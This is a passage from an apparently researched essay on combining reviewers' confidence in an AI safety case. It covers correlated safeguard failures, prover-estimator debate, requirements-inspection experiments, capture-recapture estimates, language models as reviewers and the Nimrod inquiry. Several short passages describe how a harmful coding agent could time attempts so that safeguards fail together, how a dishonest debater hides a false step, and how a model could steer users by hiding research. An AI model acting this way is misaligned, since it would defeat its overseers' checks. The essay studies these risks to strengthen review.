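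Software engineers had hoped to multiply probabilities in this way when they asked separate teams to write different programs for the same task. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Using several versions still helped. Knight and Leveson calculated that groups of three, deciding by majority vote, would be on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups would be worse than some single versions.

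Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical account of such joint failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails in situation x. If two teams work without any contact, their programs fail independently in that situation, and both fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often both fail in use, one averages θ(x)² over all the situations that arise. Because the variance of any quantity equals the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

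P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, the squared mean, is the product of the two failure rates. The second, the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between situations. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all situations are equally difficult. When one program fails, the situation is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Suppose two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time in the hardest tenth of situations and never fail otherwise. Each has an average failure rate of 1 percent. Both fail together in 1 percent of the hard situations, or one in 1,000 of all situations. Multiplying the averages gives only one in 10,000. The difference, 0.0009, is the variance of the failure rate across situations. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues with five possible situations, two programs fail together at about 110 times the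 rate given by multiplying their averages.

Two safeguards built in different ways may find different situations hard. Littlewood and Miller allowed for this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* by giving each method of development its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to have trouble with the same situations and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. The joint failure rate can therefore be lower than under independence. With the same two safeguards as before, the result depends on which situations are hard for each:

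| Hard situations for A and B | Covariance | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| The same tenth | +0.0009 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two unrelated tenths, which overlap by chance | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two tenths with no overlap | −0.0001 | Never |

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming negative covariance in a real system, and conclude that engineers have to measure dependence. That takes a lot of testing. To be 99 percent confident that a system fails in no more than one demand out of 1,000, testers need to see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure.

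These averages also hold only if situations arise with fixed frequencies. A coding agent that wanted to cause harm could wait for a hard situation or create one. If it made every attempt in the hardest tenth of situations, the two safeguards in the first row of the table would fail together in one attempt out of 100.

The same mathematics applies to reviewers. Suppose five reviewers still find 60 percent of flaws on average, but each finds 90 percent of the easy half and only 30 percent of the hard half. About 8 percent of flaws then get past all five, rather than 1 percent, and nearly all of those are hard ones. A sixth reviewer with the same training would reduce that share less than one who finds different flaws hard. Littlewood and colleagues note that this reasoning justifies having staff with diverse expertise review a system's requirements.

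A common cause thus helps an argument in which every claim has to be true, because the doubts tend to coincide, but weakens one in which a single working safeguard is enough, because the safeguards tend to fail together. A company therefore has to know how the claims are connected before it can combine the reviewers' figures.

### Arguments with more than one leg

In 2003, Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood applied ideas from software diversity to multi-legged arguments, in which two or more separate lines of reasoning support the same claim. One leg of the argument for the coding agent's sandbox might rest on break-in attempts by security staff and another on a mathematical analysis of its configuration. If an assumption behind one leg is wrong, the other may still support the claim. How much the second leg adds depends on how likely both are to be wrong together.

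Barrett and colleagues give a formula for this. If C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, then:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence, E₂, raises confidence in the claim. This factor is large if E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if the claim is also true.

Suppose the break-in attempts leave the security specialist 90 percent confident in the sandbox. The mathematical analysis would give a good result 95 percent of the time if the sandbox is sound and 20 percent of the time if it is not, so a good result raises her confidence to about 98 percent. But suppose the analysts and the break-in team relied on the same out-of-date network diagram, so that the analysis would give a good result 90 percent of the time even for an unsound sandbox. A good result then raises her confidence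 only to 90.5 percent. A reviewer who sees only one line of evidence cannot know that the diagram was shared. A board that sees two approvals may therefore count the same evidence twice.

### When majorities contradict each other

So far each reviewer has given a probability, but boards often ask for a yes or a no, and combining yes-or-no answers can produce a contradiction. Suppose three reviewers judge three claims about the coding agent and agree that the agent is acceptable only if all three claims are true.

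| | The monitor flags enough | The sandbox holds long enough | Staff respond in time | The agent is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each claim, and the claims together imply that the agent is acceptable, yet all three reviewers reject that conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The board will approve the agent if it counts votes on each claim and reject it if it counts votes on the conclusion. Giving each reviewer a veto avoids the contradiction here, because then no claim passes.

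List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* treats this as a problem of institutional design. A procedure for combining judgments has to produce judgments that are consistent (the "rationality challenge") and true (the "knowledge challenge"). List and Philip Pettit had already proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions if it accepts any consistent judgments its members make and treats all members alike and all questions alike.

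List also considers groups whose members specialise in different premises. Only the specialists on a premise judge it, and the group derives its conclusion from their answers. This treats members unequally, but it avoids the contradiction because nobody votes on the conclusion. Whether the group's judgments are also more accurate depends on how much better specialists are than generalists. The figures below use three claims and assume that reviewers make mistakes independently.

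| Procedure | Approves when all three claims are true | Approves when exactly one is false |
|---|---|---|
| Three generalists, each right 70% of the time on each claim, vote on the conclusion | 27% | 6% |
| The same generalists vote on each claim | 48% | 13% |
| One specialist per claim, right 90% of the time | 73% | 8% |
| Three such specialists per claim, nine in all, vote on their own claim | 92% | 3% |

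Voting on the conclusion leads to few wrong approvals mainly because it leads to few approvals at all. Specialisation does better overall, provided the specialists are sufficiently more accurate than the generalists. For example, a majority of three generalists who are each right 70 percent of the time is right 78 percent of the time, which is better than a lone specialist who is right 75 percent of the time.

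The calculation also assumes that the three claims are enough to make the agent acceptable. Three people considered this question in the generalists' review, but nobody did in the specialists' review, unless the company also appointed an integrating reviewer.

### Knowing something through other people

An integrating reviewer who relies on the security specialist believes the sandbox is sound without having the evidence. John Hardwig defended such beliefs in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). He argued that a person can have good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or fully judged all the work. Hardwig reasoned that if the paper produced knowledge, either people can know something without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group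 and not to any member.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, make a similar distinction between a person who learns from others and a group that holds knowledge as a whole. The difference matters when a company says that it "knows" its coding agent is safe. If it means that the integrating reviewer knows this, she needs grounds for trusting each specialist. In a later paper, Hardwig wrote that the reliability of an expert's word depends on whether she is truthful, competent, careful and able to judge the limits of her own competence. A specialist who lacks only that last ability may sign off on more than she has examined.

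If the company means that it knows as a group, it needs a way to form a joint judgment. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on judgment aggregation, contrasts a random crowd of pedestrians with groups such as expert panels, which have procedures for issuing a joint report. Five specialists who each send a form to the board without conferring are not yet a panel in this sense.

The five 95 percent figures come from five different people, so anyone using them to judge the whole must also consider how far to trust each one. Suppose the integrating reviewer thinks there is a one in ten chance that any given signature is worthless, perhaps because the specialist was rushed, and counts a claim with a worthless signature as false. Her confidence in each claim is then about 86 percent, and the guaranteed minimum probability that all five are true falls from 75 percent to less than 30 percent.

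### A flaw that nobody can locate

Even trustworthy specialists can approve every part of an argument that everyone knows to be wrong. Researchers ran into this problem while working on debate, a proposed way of training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer and split the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until a human judge can check one of them. In 2020, Beth Barnes called the difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones so that an honest opponent cannot find the false step.

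*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, and if he picks a range at random, she divides it again.

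Suppose a safety case consists of 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. A hundred specialists can each honestly report 99 percent confidence in their own claim. If the board assumes the claims are independent, it will calculate 37 percent confidence in the whole case. Without that assumption, the guaranteed minimum is zero, which is the right answer here because one claim is false. No reviewer can offer a defeater, because nobody's doubt is specific enough.

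In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what each side has to do:

1. One AI system, the prover, answers the question. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. The prover splits the question into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
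4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.
5. At each level the prover earns a reward if she correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error, and a larger error earns her more.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, he gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover then cannot point to a subclaim where he is badly wrong, so she earns very little. A flaw that nobody can find therefore helps the estimator, whereas in the earlier kind of debate it helped the dishonest side.

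Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. First, for any strategy a prover uses, there is an estimator who can on average prevent her from profiting from wrong answers, using not much more computation than she does. Second, an honest prover can earn a reward against any estimator if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. They call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. In one of their examples, two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4.

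By this definition, an argument with five claims that must all be true has a ρ of 5, because 5 percent doubt about each can add up to 25 percent doubt about the whole. This is the highest value possible with five claims, so the simplest kind of safety case is also the least stable. An argument with three supports, any two of which are enough, has a ρ of 1.5. If each support has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most 7.5 percent, however the supports are related.

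The protocol also lets the prover split a claim into only a few subclaims at each step, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The results concern average rewards and do not guarantee the right verdict in every debate. The proof that a good estimator exists constructs one using the correct answers, so training would have to find one in some other way. The protocol rejects correct arguments if they are unstable, and the researchers have not solved the problem of systematic errors by the human judge. An earlier version of the paper defined the stability condition incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who found and repaired the error became co-authors.

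Debate also needs a wider argument around it to support a safety case. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute divides that argument. Researchers would have to show that honesty is the best strategy in the debate, and separately that training has led the model to that strategy. Pfau also raises a problem that checking answers one at a time would not reveal. Each answer may look reasonable while, over many answers, the model steers its users in one direction, for example by hiding a line of research from them.

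A company could use the protocol's burden of proof when its reviewers are human. A specialist who suspects a flaw but cannot locate it would still report a low probability, and the developer would have to show that the probability was too low. This would prevent some false approvals but also let an overcautious reviewer hold up a sound system without giving a reason.

### How far to trust the numbers

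All these calculations start from numbers that somebody has to supply. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined such methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They say in their abstract that they know of little evidence that any proposed technique would give working safety engineers trustworthy results. People who propose a technique usually offer an example in which it gives a plausible answer, without testing it in experiments or against past cases. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway also found that some techniques can give implausible results.

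Bloomfield and Rushby reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that their main method for calculating probabilities, the "sum of doubts", is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This method gave the minimum of 75 percent above. They recommend it as an additional tool for comparing costs and confidence, but still put logic and the examination of doubts first. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) assesses confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, the examination of doubts, and residual risks. They calculate probabilities only for arguments that reviewers have already judged sound, so a high number cannot make up for a faulty step. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the method, states that assessors use the probabilities only to keep track of weak and strong parts and to compare arguments, not to make overall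 decisions.

This answers the counterexamples well, but it doesn't address the complaint about missing experiments, because a mathematically correct method can still mislead people who put poor estimates into it.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. It rested on three claims about how long each stage would take, and the calculation needed seven probabilities. With illustrative values, multiplying the probabilities gave 20 percent confidence, while adding up the doubts gave zero. To reach 95 percent, each probability had to be about 99.3 percent, which Barrett and colleagues consider extremely difficult to achieve.

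They also point out that every additional claim lowers the total, so an author who writes down more of her assumptions ends up with less confidence than one who leaves them out. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the figures manually to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues object that this is subjective and makes assessments harder to reproduce. They also criticise the assumption that claims are independent, because the same budget and staff may support all three stages of the response. That criticism applies to multiplying confidences. Barrett and colleagues extend it to adding up doubts, but the minimum confidence that method gives is valid however the claims depend on each other.

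In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Many doubted that anyone can reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. Barrett and colleagues still recommend assessing confidence systematically, because producing the estimates improves the safety case even if the final figure is unreliable.

They propose having language models play the experts in a version of the Delphi method, a structured procedure for collecting expert estimates, so that anyone could repeat the exercise and see the reasoning behind each figure. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong. It takes a few months to find out whether a weather forecaster's 95 percent is accurate, whereas checking a safety reviewer's 95 percent would require a long record of similar claims and their outcomes, which may never exist for rare catastrophes.

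## Experiments on how reliably reviewers find flaws

Hardly anyone can check whether a safety reviewer's 95 percent confidence is accurate, but measuring how many flaws she finds is fairly easy. An experimenter gives her a document with known flaws and counts how many of them she reports. In the 1990s software engineers ran many such experiments on requirements specifications, which set out what a program must do. People check these documents much as they check safety cases, by reading them and looking for flaws such as missing information, ambiguity and contradictions.

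### Giving each reader a separate task

When several people review a specification, they often all look for everything. Parnas and Weiss argued that this weakens reviews because no reviewer has a specific responsibility or a systematic way of meeting it. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested an alternative on 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

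The participants worked in teams of three and used one of three methods:

- **Ad hoc.** Each member received a list of the types of fault that occur in specifications, and no other help.
- **Checklist.** All members received the same detailed questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
- **Scenarios.** Each member followed a different step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. The three classes were inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions.

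Team members read alone for up to two hours, then met for up to two hours to compile a single list of faults. One specification, for a system that monitors water levels, had 24 pages and 42 known faults. The other, for a car's cruise control, had 31 pages and 26 known faults. The experimenters had not planted any of these faults. The table gives the average share of known faults that a team's final list included.

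| | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Across both documents, scenarios raised the professionals' detection rate from 21 to 38 percent and the students' from 35 to 51 percent. Checklists, the usual method in industry, did no better than having no checklist. The scenarios did well even though they addressed only about half the faults the checklist covered. In the student experiment, scenario readers found more of the faults they were looking for than readers without scenarios did, and about as many of the others, so concentrating on one class of fault did not seem to make them miss the rest.

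The evidence from professionals is thin, however. The 38 percent is an average over four inspections by three teams. Teams that started with scenarios also had to keep using them, because the experimenters feared that learning scenarios would affect how the teams used the other methods. Porter and Votta therefore could not rule out that these teams were simply better. It is also unclear why the professionals found fewer faults than the students. The students were taking a course in formal methods and most of each specification was in a formal notation, so familiarity with the notation may have mattered more than industry experience.

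A company might use similar scenarios to brief the reviewers of its coding agent. A reviewer given the checklist question "Is the on-call team large enough?" can answer yes after a glance at the rota. A reviewer following a scenario would work out how many flags the monitor produces in a shift at its current settings, compare that with the number staff can read, and discover the gap between thirty flags and two hundred.

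### Reading as a designer, a tester or a user

Perspective-based reading assigns each reviewer the viewpoint of someone who will later use the document. One reviewer reads a specification as a designer and drafts a high-level design, another reads it as a tester and writes tests, and a third reads it as a user and writes a manual. While writing a test for one requirement, for example, the tester asks whether another requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result.

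*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues) reports two tests of perspective-based reading on software developers at NASA, with 12 in a 1994 pilot study and 14 in a second run in 1995. Each developer first reviewed two documents in the usual way, then learned one perspective and reviewed two more. Some documents described everyday systems (a cash machine and a parking garage) and others NASA's flight software. The experimenters had planted between 15 and 29 errors in each document.

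The developers worked alone. To estimate what teams would find, Basili and colleagues combined the lists of three developers, one from each perspective, and averaged the results over all possible such teams. They compared these simulated teams with teams of three who had read in the usual way.

| Run and type of document | Usual method | Three perspectives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday systems | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
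| 1994, NASA software | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, everyday systems | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA software | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, both 1995 results are significant and neither 1994 result is. Between the two runs, the experimenters shortened the NASA documents, added training and moved the work from the developers' own desks to a classroom.

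Part of the improvement may have come from practice, since every developer used the new method second. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could not separate the effect of learning from that of the method. On the everyday documents in 1995, the average developer reading alone also improved, from 24.6 to 32.1 percent, about the same proportional gain as the teams made. The teams' higher scores were therefore not due only to reviewers finding different errors. A company that gives its reviewers separate perspectives may benefit mainly because each of them reads more carefully.

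### Replications that disagree

*Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarises nine earlier experiments on these methods. Eight compared scenarios or perspectives with an older method, and the ninth compared two versions of perspective-based reading.

| Experiment | Participants | New method | Did it find more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48, university | Scenarios | Yes |
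| Lucent | 18, industry | Scenarios | Yes |
| Bari | 30, university | Scenarios | No |
| Strathclyde | 50, university | Scenarios | On one document of two |
| Linköping | 24, university | Scenarios | No |
| NASA | 26, industry | Perspectives | Yes, in most comparisons |
| Kaiserslautern | 51, university | Perspectives | Yes |
| Maryland, 1998 | 66, university | Perspectives | Yes |

The Bari experiment was an independent replication that used the original researchers' materials. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, report no evidence that scenarios improved performance there, and describe difficulties in using the materials in a place with a different culture and different skills. A later meta-analysis of the five scenario experiments found that their effect sizes varied too much to treat them as measurements of the same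 effect. It offered two possible explanations. Participants in the two successful experiments knew the notation better, and they may also have been more familiar with cruise control, which was more common in American cars than in European ones. The available data were not enough to test either explanation.

Perspective-based reading assumes that people reading from different perspectives find different flaws. Regnell and colleagues then tested this assumption. They assigned 30 students at Lund University to read as designers, testers or users, ten to each perspective. Half of each group read the cash machine specification and half read the parking garage specification. The groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how fast they found them, or which ones they found. In each document, the 15 readers together found 24 defects, and all three groups found the same ten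 of these.

An experiment can also fail to find a difference because it is too small. To check this, Regnell and colleagues simulated experiments of the same size. Their test reliably detected a difference when each perspective was more than 30 percentage points better than the others at finding its own class of defect, and it sometimes detected smaller advantages. Large differences between the perspectives are therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed modest ones.

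The Lund students were in their fourth year and had very little industrial experience, and those who read as testers had trained for that role for only a few hours. A security specialist and a monitoring specialist have years of different training, so they may well find different flaws in the coding agent's safety case. The experiment is still a reason not to infer this from their job titles. Two specialists who learned about language models from the same papers may be more alike than a company would expect from their titles, and the company can find out only by comparing the flaws they report.

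### How much a single reviewer finds

The average reader in Lund found 25 percent of the known defects. The average NASA developer found 21 to 32 percent in the same two documents, depending on the run and the method. If five independent reviewers of a claim each had a 25 percent chance of finding a flaw in it, all five would miss it 24 percent of the time, compared with the 1 percent calculated earlier for reviewers who find 60 percent of flaws.

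Some of the defects in Lund were evidently much harder to find than others. Together, the 15 readers missed six of the 30 listed defects in the parking garage specification and five of the 29 in the cash machine specification. If all defects had been equally easy to find, 15 readers who each found a quarter of them would together have missed, on average, fewer than one defect in a document with 30.

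Lack of time does not seem to fully explain the low rates. In NASA's pilot study, the developers had up to three hours for each document, and only one used more than two. People who review an AI safety case for several months can run tests and learn much more about the system than these readers could, but they also face much longer documents and have less established theory to draw on. The 25 percent figure therefore can't be applied to them directly. The count also treats all flaws alike, although a reviewer who finds three quarters of the flaws in a safety case could still approve an unsafe system by missing the one that invalidates the top-level claim.

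### What happens when reviewers meet

Porter and Votta compared each team's final list of faults with the lists its members had made alone. They counted a fault as a gain if it first came up at the meeting, and as a loss if a member had found it but the team did not report it. On average, teams of professionals gained 5.0 percent of all known faults and lost 6.7 percent, while teams of students gained 3.9 percent and lost 7.2 percent. The meetings therefore produced no net improvement, and researchers in Bari and Strathclyde found the same.

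The professional teams found only about 27 percent of the faults, so the loss is large relative to what they found. The figures imply that roughly a quarter of the faults found by at least one member never reached the team's final list. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may convince a reviewer that something isn't a fault, or that she may forget it or be unable to reconstruct it. They expect the problem to be worse in industry, where one or two weeks often pass between reading and meeting, than in their experiment, where the gap was one or two days.

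These results are not a reason to do without an integrating reviewer, because everyone at those meetings had read the same document and nobody brought information that the others lacked. The coding agent's monitoring and operations teams, by contrast, could discover the conflict over flags only by comparing their figures. The experiments do give a company good reason to keep each reviewer's original list and to require a written explanation for any doubt on it that is left out of the joint report.

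### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A company that receives a list of flaws will want to know how many the reviewers missed. Software engineers estimate this with capture-recapture, a method they adapted from biologists who count fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share of it is marked. The engineers use two reviewers and treat the flaws each one finds as one catch.

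Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws in a document and reviewer B finds 10, and 4 flaws appear on both lists. B found 4 of A's 12 flaws, or one third. If B also found one third of all the flaws in the document, her 10 flaws imply a total of 30. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws and have m in common:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together they found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so 12 of the estimated 30 remain to be found. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the lists had 3 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 40, and if they had 5, it would be 24.

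The method needs overlapping assignments. If each of the coding agent's five specialists reads only her own part, no flaw can appear on two lists, so the formula divides by zero and the company gets no estimate. At least two people would need to examine the same material separately and hand in their lists before talking to each other. They could cover only part of the safety case. For example, a second containment specialist could reread the containment module, and two integrating reviewers could each check the contracts between modules.

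The formula also assumes that B is as likely to find a flaw that A missed as one that A found, which is false when the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the document contains another 15 flaws that neither reviewer can recognise, because neither knows that the security team shortens long log entries. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 45 and 27 flaws remain. Differences in difficulty can also make the estimate too low. Two reviewers who both find mainly the easy flaws will have many in common, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many are left.

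Specialisation pushes the estimate in the other direction, upwards. Suppose a document has 30 flaws, half concerning monitoring and half concerning containment. Each of two specialists finds 10 of the 15 in her own field and 2 of the 15 in the other's. Each list contains 12 flaws and the expected overlap is 2⅔, so the formula gives 54. If two reviewers are specialised but also tend to miss the same flaws, the errors may partly cancel, though nobody could tell by how much.

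Regnell and colleagues worked from a list of known defects, so the formula can be tried on real readers using their published counts from Lund. The table treats the five people who read a document from the same perspective as a single reviewer.

| Document and perspectives | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both | Estimated total | Listed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking garage: designers, testers | 18 | 18 | 13 | 25 | 30 |
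| Parking garage: designers, users | 18 | 19 | 15 | 23 | 30 |
| Parking garage: testers, users | 18 | 19 | 13 | 26 | 30 |
| Cash machine: designers, testers | 20 | 16 | 12 | 27 | 29 |
| Cash machine: designers, users | 20 | 17 | 15 | 23 | 29 |
| Cash machine: testers, users | 16 | 17 | 12 | 23 | 29 |

All six estimates are too low. The designers and users of the parking garage specification found 22 defects between them, and the formula suggests that about one was left, but there were eight. The estimates share data, so they are not independent tests, and other documents could give different results. They still fit the explanation above, since defects found from one perspective were usually found from the others too. For the coding agent, a company whose reviewers have similar training would be wise to treat the estimate as a rough minimum, and not to stop looking for flaws just because it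 is low.

### Planting flaws to test a divided review

A company can also directly measure how reliably its reviewers find flaws by planting some in a copy of the safety case, as Basili and colleagues did with specifications. The company knows how many flaws it planted, so those that all the reviewers miss still count against their score. The score is accurate only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones. People can plant only flaws they can imagine, so the score probably overstates how well reviewers find the kinds nobody has thought of.

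Such a test could also measure how restricted access affects reviewers' ability to find flaws, which the inspection experiments did not examine. Porter and Votta, Basili and colleagues, and Regnell and colleagues gave every reader the complete document and varied only how people read it. Reviewers of a frontier AI system may be unable to see some parts. For the coding agent, the company could plant ten flaws that lie within a single module and ten that arise between modules, such as a monitoring module that assumes a log delay of five seconds and a containment module that allows thirty. One group of reviewers would see their own modules and the published interfaces of the others, while a second group would see everything. The difference between the groups' scores on the flaws between modules would indicate how much restricted access reduces detection.

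Twenty planted flaws would give only a rough estimate of reviewers' detection rate. If reviewers found 12 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 81 percent. To compare two ways of dividing a review, a company would therefore need many more flaws or several safety cases. It would also need reviewers who had not seen the documents before.

### Language models as reviewers

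Safety cases are harder to review than the short specifications in these experiments. A safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers sometimes have to work out the argument from the text before they can judge it, which Kelly has called industrial archaeology. This can exhaust them so much that they comment on the presentation and not on the reasoning. Authors also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do.

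Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested whether language models could take over some of this work. They used four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed published arguments about part of a self-driving system, a lane management system for cars, a pump that gives patients painkillers, and a messaging server. Each review applied one of four criteria from the GSN standard:

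1. whether a reader can follow how the evidence connects to the claims;
2. whether the argument is free of structural errors, such as circular reasoning;
3. whether it is complete and unambiguous enough to understand;
4. whether the premises are sufficient for the conclusion, or a defeater undermines them.

Yu and colleagues used three sets of instructions. The simplest supplied the argument and the criterion. The second added steps for identifying an issue, describing it and suggesting a remedy, and the third also included an example review written by a person. The experiment ran every combination of four models, four arguments, four criteria and the three sets of instructions five times, producing 960 reviews.

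The models scored each argument from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but they did not agree about which argument deserved which score. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all raters always agree and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. The twelve kappa values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were negative. Kappa probably overstates the disagreement, because it counts a 2 and a 3 as just as different as a 1 and a 5. Even so, an average score from several models would give a decision-maker very little information about a particular safety case.

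Two co-authors agreed on guidelines for judging the reviews, and one of them then rated all the reviews, again from 1 (best) to 5. With the simplest instructions, average ratings for how informative the reviews were ranged from 2.65 to 3.65. With step-by-step instructions, they improved to between 1.1 and 2.05. In one good review, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that no evidence supported the claim that the pump's designers had dealt with the danger of giving too much painkiller. All four models sometimes made things up, for example by referring to nonexistent parts of an argument. Some failed to list all the elements with duplicate labels, although the instructions asked for this and an ordinary program could do it. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the models' reviews.

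Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each argument, so they could not calculate what share of the real flaws a model found or what share of its reports were correct. A review can be informative and coherent and still overlook the most serious problem. The ratings came from one member of the research team, so they are weaker evidence than ratings from several outsiders would be. The arguments had between 24 and 76 elements, far fewer than a full safety case, and the models judged only the text, without access to the tests and records behind it. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

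Several models that disagree this much may still not make up for each other's mistakes. The low kappa shows only that their scores differ, and two models can score an argument differently after missing the same flaw. To find out whether a second model adds anything, a company would have to plant flaws and compare which ones each model finds, as it would with human reviewers.

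## What happened when aviation, nuclear power and mathematics divided a review

The readers in those experiments spent a few hours on short documents, and no one's safety depended on their decisions. Reviews of aircraft, reactors and proofs take years and rarely leave a clear record of what each reviewer examined and what each took on trust. Four reviews left such a record, two of them because aircraft later crashed.

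### The Nimrod: three organisations behind one safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry that the accident was the largest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War.

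The enemy's presence cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. A military Board of Inquiry still concluded that escaped fuel had probably caught fire on a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave accepts this in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the summary of his review, and adds that the fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. He traces the danger to three changes. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, and its successor company added a cooling system in about 1979 and made the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989.

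From September 2002, British regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. Three organisations shared the work on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005.

| Organisation | Its part | What it relied on | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Found and assessed the hazards | A belief, common among those involved, that 30 years of flying had shown the aircraft to be safe | Left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" |
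| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Managed and accepted BAE's work, then classified the remaining risks | BAE's presentation of the task as complete | Did not read BAE's reports carefully |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | The same presentation | Did not read BAE's reports at all |

Some hazards were both open and unclassified, so the two percentages can't be added. One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire at the duct.

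The three organisations met in 2004 for BAE to hand over its work. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the others the misleading impression that it had finished properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ had never clarified its role. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions and then signed off the work, contrary to the relevant regulations. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, also signed. In the last phase the team classified H73 as "tolerable".

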